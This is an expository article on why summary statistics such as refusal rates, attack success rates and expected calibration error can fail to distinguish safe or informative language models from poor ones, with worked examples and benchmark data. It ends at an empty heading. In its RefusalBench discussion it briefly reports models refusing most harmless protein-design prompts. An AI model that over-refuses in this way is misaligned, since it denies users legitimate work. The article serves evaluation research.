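# Summary statistics that cannot distinguish a good model from a bad one

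## What it means for a score to miss the property it is read as measuring

People who build, buy or regulate AI language models mostly rely on summary statistics rather than reading a model's answers one by one. These are single numbers computed from many outputs, such as the share of dangerous requests a model declined or the share of attacks that got past its safeguards. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) observes that such scores now shape pre-release testing, procurement guidelines and model cards (the documents developers publish alongside a model). Readers usually take a score as a sign of a property they cannot observe directly, such as safety, but some scores come out the same, or better, for a model that lacks that property.

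Suppose a tester gives three models the same 1,000 prompts. Half are harmful (such as how to poison a neighbour) and half are harmless (such as how to store bleach). Each model declines 500, so each has a refusal rate of 50%. The careful model declines every harmful prompt and answers every harmless one. The coin-flip model ignores the content and declines half of each group. The inverted model answers every harmful prompt and declines every harmless one.

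| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Refusal rate | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 500 of 500 | 0 of 500 | 50% | 1 |
| Coin-flip | 250 of 500 | 250 of 500 | 50% | 0 |
| Inverted | 0 of 500 | 500 of 500 | 50% | −1 |

Youden's J comes from medical testing, where W. J. Youden proposed it in 1950. It equals the true positive rate (TPR, the share of real positives that a test flags) minus the false positive rate (FPR, the share of real negatives that it wrongly flags). Here a harmful prompt is a positive and a refusal is a flag:

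TPR = harmful prompts refused / all harmful prompts

FPR = harmless prompts refused / all harmless prompts

J = TPR − FPR

With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the refusal rate is (TPR + FPR) / 2. So the refusal rate is half the sum of two numbers and J is their difference, and a sum pins down a difference only at the extremes. If the refusal rate is R, then J can lie anywhere from −2 × min(R, 1 − R) to +2 × min(R, 1 − R). At R = 50% that is the whole range from −1 to 1. At R = 95% it is only −0.1 to 0.1. (So a very high refusal rate on a balanced set of prompts is informative after all: it shows that the model barely discriminates, which is probably not what anyone quoting it had in mind.)

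A statistic is insensitive to a property when it can take the same value for two models that differ in that property. Calling a statistic insensitive therefore requires naming the property. For example, the refusal rate measures how often someone sending a given mix of prompts will be refused, but it doesn't show whether the model can tell a poisoner from someone with a harmless question about bleach.

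A summary can discard information and still be useful, as long as it keeps the property of interest. The refusal rate, for example, reduces the 2^1000 possible patterns of a thousand yes-or-no outcomes to 1,001 values, which is why people compute it.

In a classic demonstration of this, Francis Anscombe published four datasets in 1973, each with eleven points. In all four, the mean of x is 9, the mean of y is 7.50, the correlation is 0.816 and the best-fitting line is y = 3 + 0.5x, but their graphs look completely different. The first shows a loose linear trend and the second a smooth curve. In the third, ten points lie on a straight line and one stray point tilts the fitted line away from them. In the fourth, ten points share one x value and a single distant point creates the entire correlation. These statistics give a reader the mean of y but leave out nearly everything about how y depends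 on x.

### The metrics and what they compute

Most statistics about language models need a judge, which can be a person, a program or another model that labels or compares outputs. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) represent the judge as a function that takes a model's response and the original prompt and returns 1 or 0. Three of the four main metrics in this area are averages of these values.

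Refusal rate = prompts the model declines / all prompts

Attack success rate (ASR) = attack goals on which the judge returns 1 / all attack goals

Win rate = comparisons in which the judge prefers this model's answer / all comparisons

An attack is an attempt to make the model produce something its developer wants it to withhold, often by rewording a harmful request or adding text to it. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the attack success rate (ASR), which is an estimate, from the estimand, which is the quantity a tester wants to know. The estimand is the probability that an attack succeeds by the correct criteria, as an ideal expert would apply them. The judge stands in for that expert, often poorly. Win rates have an extra step, because a leaderboard usually covers many models and has to merge their head-to-head results into one number per model. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the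 noises of LLM Evals*, calls this merging "necessarily lossy" because it blends how two particular models compare with how each fares against all the others.

The remaining metric concerns confidence. A model is calibrated if, among the answers to which it attaches a confidence of 80%, it gets 80% right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from that ideal. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the standard formula, which sorts N predictions into M bins by confidence:

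ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|, summed over bins m = 1 to M

Here |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in bin m, acc(Bₘ) is the fraction of them that are correct and conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence. An ECE of zero means perfect calibration. ECE has known flaws as an estimate, but even with unlimited data it would not measure resolution, which is how far a model's confidence separates cases that turn out differently. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense mention a model that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. A second model could also be right 70% of the time but report a confidence of 1 for every correct answer and 0 for every wrong one. Both have an ECE of zero, but only the second model's user can tell which answers to throw out.

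AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does pick up that difference. It is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one:

AUROC = Pr(score of a random positive > score of a random negative), counting ties as half

With correct answers as the positives, the model that always reports 70% gets an AUROC of 0.5, the value for guessing, and the other model gets 1. But AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, raising every confidence equally leaves it unchanged, even though a calibrated model would then be overconfident. Because AUROC can miss calibration and ECE can miss resolution, neither is a good substitute for the other.

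### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. They call the attribute a test is supposed to measure a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which a measurement reflects the concept it is named for. In a 1955 passage quoted in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote that the question of construct validity arises whenever someone interprets a test as a measure of an attribute that has no operational definition. It arises when a set of prompts is used to measure safety, but not when a ruler is used to measure length.

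Construct validity has no formula, but *The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines it fairly precisely. A test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's outcome. The three models show that the refusal rate fails the causal condition. If the careful model were retrained step by step into the inverted one, answering one more harmful prompt each time it refused one more harmless prompt, J would fall from 1 to −1 while the refusal rate stayed the same.

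*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) instead follows an older view that validity belongs to a particular interpretation and use of a score, not to the test itself. This disagreement matters less here than in the philosophy of measurement, because the refusal rate is a bad measure of discrimination on either view.

Measuring precisely does not help if the definition is wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a tester who counts as unsafe any response containing the word "hibiscus". A program could apply that definition without error, but the resulting number would have nothing to do with safety.

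### Four ways to miss the property

A score can miss the property it is read as measuring in several ways. Two models that differ in the property may have the same true value, meaning the value the statistic would reach with unlimited data from the same source. Their true values may differ, but no feasible sample would reveal the difference. The score may depend mainly on something other than the property. Or it may rank the worse model above the better one.

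In the refusal example, the score fails because two different models have the same true value, which can easily happen whenever a score adds together separate behaviours. HarmBench is a widely used set of prompts that try to elicit harmful output, and HELM Safety, a leaderboard run from Stanford, reports one score for it. Stewart and colleagues analysed 398 of its items: 199 direct harmful requests, 99 harmful requests set inside a longer scenario and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. A model that refused all 298 harmful requests but recited every copyrighted passage would pass 298 of the 398 items and score about 0.75. So would a model that recited nothing but helped with 100 of the harmful requests. Adding more items in the same proportions would still leave the two models with equal scores.

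Those two models are invented, but in real models too, doing well on one behaviour does not guarantee doing well on another. Stewart and colleagues estimated a separate underlying ability for each kind of item across 81 models. Ability on direct requests correlated at 0.785 with ability on scenario requests, but at only 0.451 with ability on copyright. A statistical model with three abilities also predicted held-out results better than the best one with a single ability. The other three relevant datasets in HELM Safety could not help test this, because nearly every model passed nearly every item. Their average pass rates were between 0.92 and 0.94, which left little room for differences between models to show.

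A statistic's true value can differ between a good model and a bad one even when no feasible sample reveals the difference. *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models* (Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this problem. It defines a metric as evaluable if, for any tolerance and level of confidence, some finite amount of data lets a procedure compare any two models and pick one whose true value is no worse than the other's, up to that tolerance. In a weaker version, the pick may also be worse by a constant factor. Some common metrics fail even the weaker version because rare events can determine their value.

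Cross-entropy, for example, is the average of −log of the probability a model assigns to real text. If a model assigns probability zero to a document that makes up one in a million of all real documents, its true cross-entropy is infinite. A test on 10,000 documents will miss that document about 99 times in 100, and the measured score will then give no sign of the problem.

Averages of yes-or-no outcomes, such as a refusal rate, are evaluable in this sense, and the theorem does not apply to them. But a small sample can still miss rare failures. If a model gives out a lethal recipe on one prompt in a million, a tester who draws prompts at random needs about three million of them for a 95% chance of seeing it happen once. Until it happens, the usual error bars don't reflect the risk, because they are computed from a sample in which nothing went wrong.

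Scores can also change for reasons that have little to do with the property. Psychometricians call this construct-irrelevant variance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of AI that raises scores by making answers longer or superficially more fluent without making them better. HarmBench's copyright items may be another case. Stewart and colleagues suggest that whether a model recites a copyrighted text depends mostly on what it memorised in training, and much less on any tendency to refuse.

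The measuring apparatus can also make a score miss its intended property. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) describes safety scores that depend on the model under test, a judge model and an auditor model, and it estimates how much each contributes. It uses partial η², the share of variance a factor explains once the other factors' contributions are set aside (so the shares need not add up to 1). This was 0.52 for the model under test, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. The model under test matters most, as it should, but a good part of any single score still reflects the choice of apparatus. Most of the judge's contribution cancels when testers report differences between models, but the auditor's does not.

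The worst outcome is a reversed ranking, because a buyer who trusts the score then picks the wrong model with confidence. Wang, Han and colleagues found a clean case in R-Judge, a benchmark that asks a model whether stored records of AI agents at work are unsafe. Its headline metric is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) and recall (another name for the true positive rate). If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, a model that answers "unsafe" every time has precision π and recall 1, which gives

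F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, π is 0.527, so this useless policy scores 0.690. It scores higher than five of the 21 models tested, all of which distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records, correctly gives the same policy 0.5.

Refusal rates can reverse a ranking among released models as well. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, tested 19 models on sets of three protein-design prompts that pose the same task and differ only in biological risk. Kimi K2.6 refused 94.6% of all prompts and Grok 4.20 refused 46.3%. Anyone who reads refusal as caution would put Kimi first. Its J was 0.038, against 0.787 for Grok. (J is a summary statistic too, and its value depends on which prompts the tester counts as positives.)

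### Why this is different from sampling noise

Ordinary sampling noise is a more familiar and less serious problem. Wang's 2025 paper divides it into data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, and prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers when asked the same question again. Suppose one model answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and another answers 52 correctly. The standard deviation of such a count is √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5, so a gap of two is very little evidence that the second model is better.

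Adding questions reduces this kind of noise, because the standard error of an average is √(variance / N), where N is the number of questions. Better analysis also reduces it. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that a naive comparison of two models scoring around 50% needs a gap of 11 percentage points to reach statistical significance. Comparing the models question by question and averaging over repeated answers lowers that to between 2 and 4 points.

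None of this helps when the statistic is insensitive. With 1,000 prompts, the refusal rates of the careful, coin-flip and inverted models each have a standard error of about 1.6 points. With a million prompts, the standard error falls to 0.05 points, but all three rates are still 50%. The extra data only makes the tester more confident that the models are alike. Chouldechova and colleagues give a similar example from medicine, a trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. Adding patients would not make that comparison meaningful.

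Many evaluators do not account for noise. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that only 16% of the language-model benchmarks reviewed by Bean and colleagues used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Reported standard errors are typically 40 to 60% too small, according to work by Messing summarised in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). Fixing these problems makes a score repeatable, but it can still measure the wrong property.

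### What different kinds of evidence can establish

A proof covers every model that meets its assumptions, but does not show whether any released model behaves that way. If a model built without the property still scores well, the score does not require the property, but this does not show how often real models score well without it. An experiment on models already known to differ in the property can show whether a score responds to the difference, provided the experimenters address rival explanations such as memorisation or plain instruction-following, as the grading rubric in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) asks. Surveys show how common a weakness is, but not whether a particular score has it. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports that only 38% of the benchmarks reviewed ground their definitions or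 proxies in an established framework, regulation or social standard, and *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026) documents metrics that share a familiar name but use different judges and ways of averaging. A deployment record shows what people reported once a system was in use. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) cautions that a lower count of crashes or disengagements (moments when the automated system hands back control) does not show that one self-driving system is safer than another until someone has established how those events relate to safety.

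## Proofs about calibration error

A model that always reports its base rate (its overall share of right answers) as its confidence has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, as when a model that is right 70% of the time always reports 70% confidence. All its answers fall at one confidence level, so ECE averages only one gap between confidence and accuracy, and that gap is zero. This holds even though the model reports the same confidence for its right and wrong answers.

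Statisticians have long known that calibration is a poor measure of accuracy. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) traces the point to a 1983 paper by DeGroot and Fienberg. Later work shows how much information ECE omits and how much of it a better measure could recover.

### What the Brier score picks up

Suppose three models answer the same questions and each gets 60% right. The first assigns 60% confidence to every answer. The second assigns 90% to half of its answers and 30% to the rest, and it is right exactly that often in each half. The third has the same accuracy as the second on each half, but it assigns 100% and 40%, which is ten points too high in both cases.

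The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. For the first model it is

0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.24

The second model's Brier score is 0.09 on the confident half (0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9²) and 0.21 on the other half (0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3²), which averages to 0.15. Both models have an ECE of zero.

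A decomposition that Allan Murphy published in 1973 shows where the difference comes from. Group the answers by stated confidence. Let fₖ be the confidence in group k, oₖ the share of that group that is right, wₖ the group's share of all answers and ō the overall accuracy. With y as the outcome, the average squared difference within a group splits into two parts:

average of (fₖ − y)² = (fₖ − oₖ)² + oₖ(1 − oₖ)

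The first part is the group's miscalibration. The second is the variance of the outcomes inside the group. The variance of all the outcomes together, ō(1 − ō), equals the average variance inside the groups plus the variance between them. Substituting this into the first equation and averaging over groups gives

Brier score = Σ wₖ(fₖ − oₖ)² − Σ wₖ(oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

Murphy calls the three terms reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Despite its name, reliability is an error, so lower is better. Uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for all three models because they are equally accurate. The first model has no resolution because its only group has the same accuracy as the whole. The accuracies of the second model's groups are 30 points above and below the average, so its resolution is 0.3² = 0.09, and 0.24 − 0.09 = 0.15. ECE depends only on the same gaps as the reliability term, so resolution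 cannot affect it.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 90% or 30%, correctly | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| 100% or 40%, ten points too high | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.81 |

The third model has the worst ECE, but its Brier score is far better than that of the model that always states 60%. Its fault is also easier to fix. Anyone with some graded answers could notice the overconfidence and subtract ten points from its stated confidence, which would turn it into the second model. Adjusting the constant 60% would not help separate right answers from wrong ones, because every answer would still have the same stated confidence.

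Real confidences take many values, so testers usually sort them into bins, which makes the decomposition approximate. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) notes that it is exact only if scores barely vary inside each bin. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) avoids bins by fitting a rising curve from confidence to outcome and measuring how much the Brier score improves, though a small sample can inflate the improvement. Both papers compare the terms only within a dataset, because the uncertainty term depends on the share of questions the model gets right.

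### Calibrated on average, wrong in every case

Resolution measures the differences in risk that a model's confidence scores reflect, and grouping loss measures the differences they miss. *Beyond Calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that assigns a 60% risk of cancer to a group of people, 60% of whom have it. Everyone in one half of the group has cancer, but only 20% of the other half do. The classifier is perfectly calibrated, but its estimate for every patient is 40 percentage points away from the rate in their half of the group.

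In general, the expected Brier score is the sum of three losses. Calibration loss is the average squared gap between the stated score and the group's true rate. Grouping loss is the average squared gap between the group's rate and each individual's true probability. Irreducible loss is the randomness that would remain even if someone knew those probabilities. For the cancer classifier these are 0, 0.16 and 0.08, which add up to 0.24, the same expected score as that of the model that always states 60%.

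A classifier can be calibrated and as accurate as possible, yet never give the true probability. Perez-Lebel and colleagues construct one whose scores are always on the same side of 50% as the true probabilities, so no one could improve its yes-or-no decisions. Recalibration doesn't help, because it changes the score given to a group of cases without splitting the group.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues looked for grouping loss in real networks by dividing cases with similar scores into regions and comparing the outcomes. This gives only a lower bound on the loss, since nobody observes the true probabilities. Most of the 15 image classifiers they tested showed substantial grouping loss on paintings, toys and origami versions of familiar objects, but little or none on ordinary photographs. A text classifier showed it on five new topics but not on the five it had trained on. So calibration may be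 a poorer guide to individual cases when the inputs are unfamiliar.

*Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) applied grouping loss to generative language models. If a model always gives the same answer to a question, that answer's true probability of being right is either 1 or 0, and any confidence in between counts as an individual error. Some grouping loss is therefore unavoidable in practice. It is a reasonable criticism of a model when someone could have split up the answers given the same confidence, for instance by noticing that the model is overconfident about chemistry and underconfident about history.

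### Trouble with measuring calibration itself

The failures described so far concern properties that ECE was not designed to measure, but ECE is also an unreliable measure of calibration.

One problem is that tiny changes in confidence can produce huge changes in ECE. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, give an example with just two equally common cases, a and b. The outcome is always 0 for a and always 1 for b. A predictor that states 1/2 for both has an ECE of zero. Now lower the prediction for a by a tiny amount ε and raise the prediction for b by ε. Each case has become its own group, with a true rate of 0 or 1, and ECE jumps to 1/2 − ε. With ε = 0.001, a change of a tenth of a percentage point moves ECE from 0 to 0.499. (The change also turns a useless predictor into one that ranks the two cases perfectly.)

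Binning does not fix this. With an even number of equal bins, there is a boundary at 1/2, so the two predictions fall in different bins and the binned ECE is about 1/2. With an odd number, both predictions fall in the middle bin and the binned ECE is 0. Testers commonly use either 10 or 15 bins. Błasiok and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which changing the number of bins changed which of two models looked better calibrated.

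ECE can also give an honest, well-informed forecaster a worse score than an ignorant one. Hartline and colleagues consider a group of people who each have their own true probability of some outcome, with every value between 1/3 and 2/3 equally likely. The informed forecaster knows these probabilities and states them. No two are the same, so each prediction forms a group of one, in which the observed rate can only be 0 or 1. The gap between the prediction and the observed rate is therefore at least 1/3 for everyone and averages about 0.48. The ignorant forecaster states 50% for everybody. That makes one large group, where the only error comes from sampling and is around 0.004 with 10,000 people.

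The same holds for any set of results. Replacing every confidence with the average confidence changes the ECE from the average of the absolute gaps to the absolute value of the average gap, which can never be larger. So deleting all the information in a model's confidences never makes its measured ECE worse. Hartline and colleagues prove the same inequality for every calibration measure known before theirs, including the continuous ones.

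In practice, the penalty for honesty matters mostly when the test set is small or ECE is computed without bins. If the tester in the example used ten equal bins, the informed forecaster's expected score would be about 0.008 instead of 0.48. That is still worse than 0.004, but the gap shrinks as the test set grows.

### The proposed repairs

Błasiok and colleagues propose instead measuring the average distance between a model's confidences and those of the nearest perfectly calibrated model. In the two-case example this distance is ε, so the jump disappears. However, the exact distance depends on the questions, and testers usually work only with confidences and outcomes. From those alone, no method can do better than a quadratic approximation, which means roughly that a distance of 0.01 may look like one of 0.1. They recommend interval calibration and Laplace kernel calibration, two approximations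 that reach this limit or come close in practice. For testers who want to use bins, they suggest shifting the boundaries at random and adding the average bin width to the result.

Two other measures express miscalibration as the loss from trusting a model. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) defines U-calibration as the most that anyone could lose, across all decisions with bounded stakes, by acting on the model's confidences instead of the base rate. Calibration decision loss replaces the base rate with a recalibrated version of the same model. It is never more than twice the ECE, so a low ECE does guarantee that acting on the model's confidences loses little compared with recalibrating them first.

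Hartline and colleagues' measure does not penalize honest forecasts. It splits the predictions into two bins at a random boundary, adds up the prediction errors in each bin, squares the two totals, divides their sum by T² and averages over all possible boundaries. The usual squared version of ECE also divides each bin's squared total by the size of that bin, so each occupied bin adds about the same amount of noise, and a forecaster can reduce the noise by putting everything in one bin. When all bins have the same divisor, the total noise does not depend on how the forecaster groups the cases, so the expected score is lowest when the forecaster states the true probabilities.

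That solves the incentive problem in the one setting the proof covers, where the forecaster makes all the predictions before seeing any outcomes. But it hardly helps anyone who wants to find out how much a model knows. On 1,000 questions, the expected score is 0.00024 for the model that always states 60% and 0.00015 for the one that correctly states 90% or 30%. The informed model scores better, but both scores shrink towards zero as the test grows, as they must for any calibrated model.

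Feng and colleagues compare two models directly using the informativeness gap, which is the largest advantage that one model's confidences can give a decision-maker over the other's, across all decisions with bounded stakes. The measures give the following results for the three models that are right 60% of the time.

| Measure | Always 60% | 90% or 30% | 100% or 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
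| Distance to calibration | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| U-calibration | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Calibration decision loss | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Truthful measure, very large sample | 0 | 0 | 0.007 |
| Informativeness gap over "always 60%" | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The first two models differ only in the last row. The 0.30 is the average gain per question for someone who must bet for or against each answer being right. A bet for an answer wins 0.4 if the answer is right and loses 0.6 if it is wrong, while a bet against it loses 0.4 if the answer is right and wins 0.6 if it is wrong. If the model always states 60%, either bet gains nothing on average. With either of the other models, the bettor gains 0.3 per question on average by betting for the half of the answers the model is more confident in and against the rest.

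One drawback of the gap is that it is measured in each direction, and the two results can favour different models. The constant 60% has a gap of 0.10 over the overconfident model, because some bets make sense only for someone who is nearly certain, and a false 100% leads the bettor to take them. The gap also reflects the decision that most favours one model, which may not be a decision that any actual user faces. Finally, Feng and colleagues prove that no measure that closely tracks the informativeness gap can be continuous, meaning that it changes only slightly whenever the confidences do.

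### What calibration is for

Defenders of calibration can accept all of this, because they never offered it as a measure of knowledge. In *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, Gopalan and Hu (2025) explain its purpose using the decision to carry an umbrella. Suppose that getting caught in the rain without one is a loss of 0.9 and carrying one on a dry day is a loss of 0.1. The sensible rule is to carry it whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. If the forecast is calibrated, this is the best possible rule for someone who sees only the forecast, and its average loss equals the loss the forecast implies. The same holds for people with other losses and thresholds. If the forecast is miscalibrated, they would need to know how it is miscalibrated to choose the best rule.

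A forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day, in a city where it rains on 30% of days, is calibrated. People who follow the forecast will carry an umbrella every day, which is the right policy for someone who knows only the climate. Gopalan and Hu say that calibration "does not guarantee utility" and that nobody should judge a forecaster by calibration alone.

A model that always stated the true probability would be calibrated, so clear miscalibration, measured on enough data, shows that a model's confidences are not true probabilities. A calibrated model can still have other faults. Multicalibration is a stronger requirement, under which the confidences must be calibrated within each of many subgroups. With a rich enough collection of subgroups, it does guarantee accurate predictions, roughly because a model that gives every case the same probability fails the requirement when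 outcome rates differ between subgroups.

Gopalan and Hu list four properties people might want in a measure of calibration error: preserving the guarantee for decision-makers, being efficient to estimate, being robust to small changes, and extending beyond yes-or-no outcomes. No single measure has all four, and ECE has only the first.

This defence works for calibration as a concept, but it is less helpful to someone choosing between models by their ECE, because a developer can lower a model's ECE just by making its confidences less varied.

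### Tests on language models

This happens in experiments on language models. In *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to convert raw confidence scores into probabilities of being right. One raw score came from asking Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, whether its own answer was true. On a set of science questions, converting this score cut ECE from 0.381 to 0.026, but AUROC was 0.482 before and 0.481 after, slightly worse than guessing. The large drop in ECE came with no improvement in separating right answers from wrong ones.

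Srey and colleagues also prove a limit on what such conversions can do. If p is the model's accuracy and I is the mutual information between the score and correctness (how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other), then

|AUROC − 0.5| ≤ √( I / (2p(1 − p)) )

At 60% accuracy, a score that carries 0.001 nats of information about correctness must have an AUROC within 0.046 of 0.5, the value for guessing. Converting the score cannot add information. AUROC did rise sharply in some of the tests, once from 0.175 to 0.822, but in those cases the raw score was already informative. It tended to be higher for incorrect predictions than for correct ones, and the network learned to reverse it.

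Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, compared ways of getting a model to state its confidence before it answers. Their method, EliCal, first trains the model to predict how consistent its answers will be, then adjusts those predictions using a small number of graded answers. An alternative, Thermometer, rescales the model's probabilities by a learned factor. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged over five question sets, the two had nearly the same ECE (0.05 for EliCal and 0.06 for Thermometer), but EliCal's AUROC was 0.84 and Thermometer's was 0.59. Ni and colleagues found that rescaling methods of this kind mostly shrank all confidences towards the average accuracy, much as the proofs would suggest.

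The paper also reports that EliCal and a simpler method trained only on graded answers had similarly low ECE in most cases. This is weaker evidence, because the better method had the lower ECE (0.05 versus 0.15) with 1,000 graded answers, where the two methods' AUROCs differ most.

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) ran a more careful test in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, registering their hypotheses in advance. They took three confidence signals from five small Qwen2.5 models answering factual and mathematical questions: the confidence the model states in words, the confidence a simple classifier reads from its internal activity, and the agreement among ten sampled answers. They predicted that ECE would rank agreement first and stated confidence last. Instead, the ECEs were 0.043 for agreement, 0.037 for the classifier and 0.036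 for stated confidence, and the difference between best and worst was well within the margin of error.

But those figures came from different sets of questions, because not every signal was available for every question. On the 842 questions with all three signals, the tie disappears.

| Signal | ECE, 15 bins | ECE, 10 bins | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
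| Internal classifier | 0.050 | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.070 | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Choosing the signal with the lowest ECE would mean choosing stated confidence, which is the least informative. Agreement has about twice the ECE of stated confidence, but it also has twice the resolution and the best Brier score. The ECE comparison also depends on the number of bins. With 15 bins, the internal classifier looks clearly worse calibrated than stated confidence, but with 10 they are almost level.

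Stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed close to the base rate of 28% after recalibration. Before recalibration, when asked for a number from 0 to 100, the models gave 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases. Afterward, stated confidence never exceeded 50% in nine of the ten combinations of model and question type. Ghosh and colleagues tested only one family of small models, and agreement takes about ten times as much compute, so their ranking of the signals may not carry over to larger models. The problem with ECE probably does carry over, since it follows from the arithmetic.

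Recalibration can lower ECE while making forecasts less useful for decisions. Feng and colleagues asked four language models for the probability of rain or of a rise in the price of Bitcoin, then applied six common recalibration methods. Several of the methods often had this effect, as measured by the informativeness gap. In one Bitcoin task, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite were almost tied on both ECE (0.164 and 0.168) and the Brier score (0.283 and 0.284), but the informativeness gap was 0.118 in Gemini's favour and 0.042 in GPT-4o mini's. This case shows that near-ties on both scores can hide differences that matter for particular decisions, even though the Brier score includes resolution. Feng and colleagues picked it as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

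Most researchers who work on model confidence know about the problem. *CALIBER* (2026) warns that ECE "can be misleading on its own". *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports AUROC alongside ECE for the same reason, and *Beyond Confidence* (2026) uses Murphy's decomposition.

Calibration and resolution can also improve together. *Beyond Calibration* (2026), which shares its main title with the paper by Perez-Lebel and colleagues, compared the confidence that models state before and after solving a problem. In most subjects, the confidence stated afterwards had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on mathematics, AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.79. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* found that a classifier applied to a model's internal activity had a smaller reliability error and a higher resolution than the model's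 stated confidence. In both comparisons, someone choosing by calibration alone would usually have picked the more informative signal.

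## Proofs about what a finite test can show

ECE does not measure resolution, even with unlimited data. Safety tests are also limited because they are finite. A test may be too small to reveal a rare failure, or it may leave out the situations in which two models behave differently. More prompts of the same kind solve only the first problem.

### Passing with no failures

Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of uses, and a tester tries it on n uses picked at random. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves open at 95% confidence:

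p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

With 1,000 tests, the bound is about 0.3%. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the classic 1983 warning that seeing no events does not mean the risk is zero.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing 1,000 tests | Expected failures in ten million uses |
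|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.00004 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.368 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.905 | 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.999 | 10 |

The last two models differ a hundredfold in the harm they do, but both usually pass. If a tester starts out thinking the two are equally likely, a clean result should raise the probability of the safer one to only 52%. A single failure would favour the worse model by about 95 to 1, but even that model produces a failure in fewer than one test in ten.

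Public benchmarks are often too small to rule out rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model with a true failure rate of one in 1,000 has a 73% chance of passing all 313 prompts in StrongREJECT, a common set of harmful requests. The largest of the eight test suites it reviews has 2,100 prompts, and passing all of them puts an upper bound of 0.14% on the failure rate. Seven of the eight suites have at least a 95% chance of catching a model that fails one time in 100, so they are reasonably good at finding models that fail often.

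The same arithmetic applies in aviation. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical testing cannot establish the reliability of life-critical software. By the rule of three, showing that a system fails less than once in a billion hours requires three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

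The bound also assumes that the tester samples from real use, that the judge catches every failure and that the results are independent. If a benchmark consists of 100 requests in ten wordings each, and a model always passes or fails all ten wordings together, the 1,000 prompts count as only 100 independent ones and the bound rises to 3%. A test with no failures also cannot show that some risk remains, because the matching lower bound is zero, as *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

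### Asking the same question again

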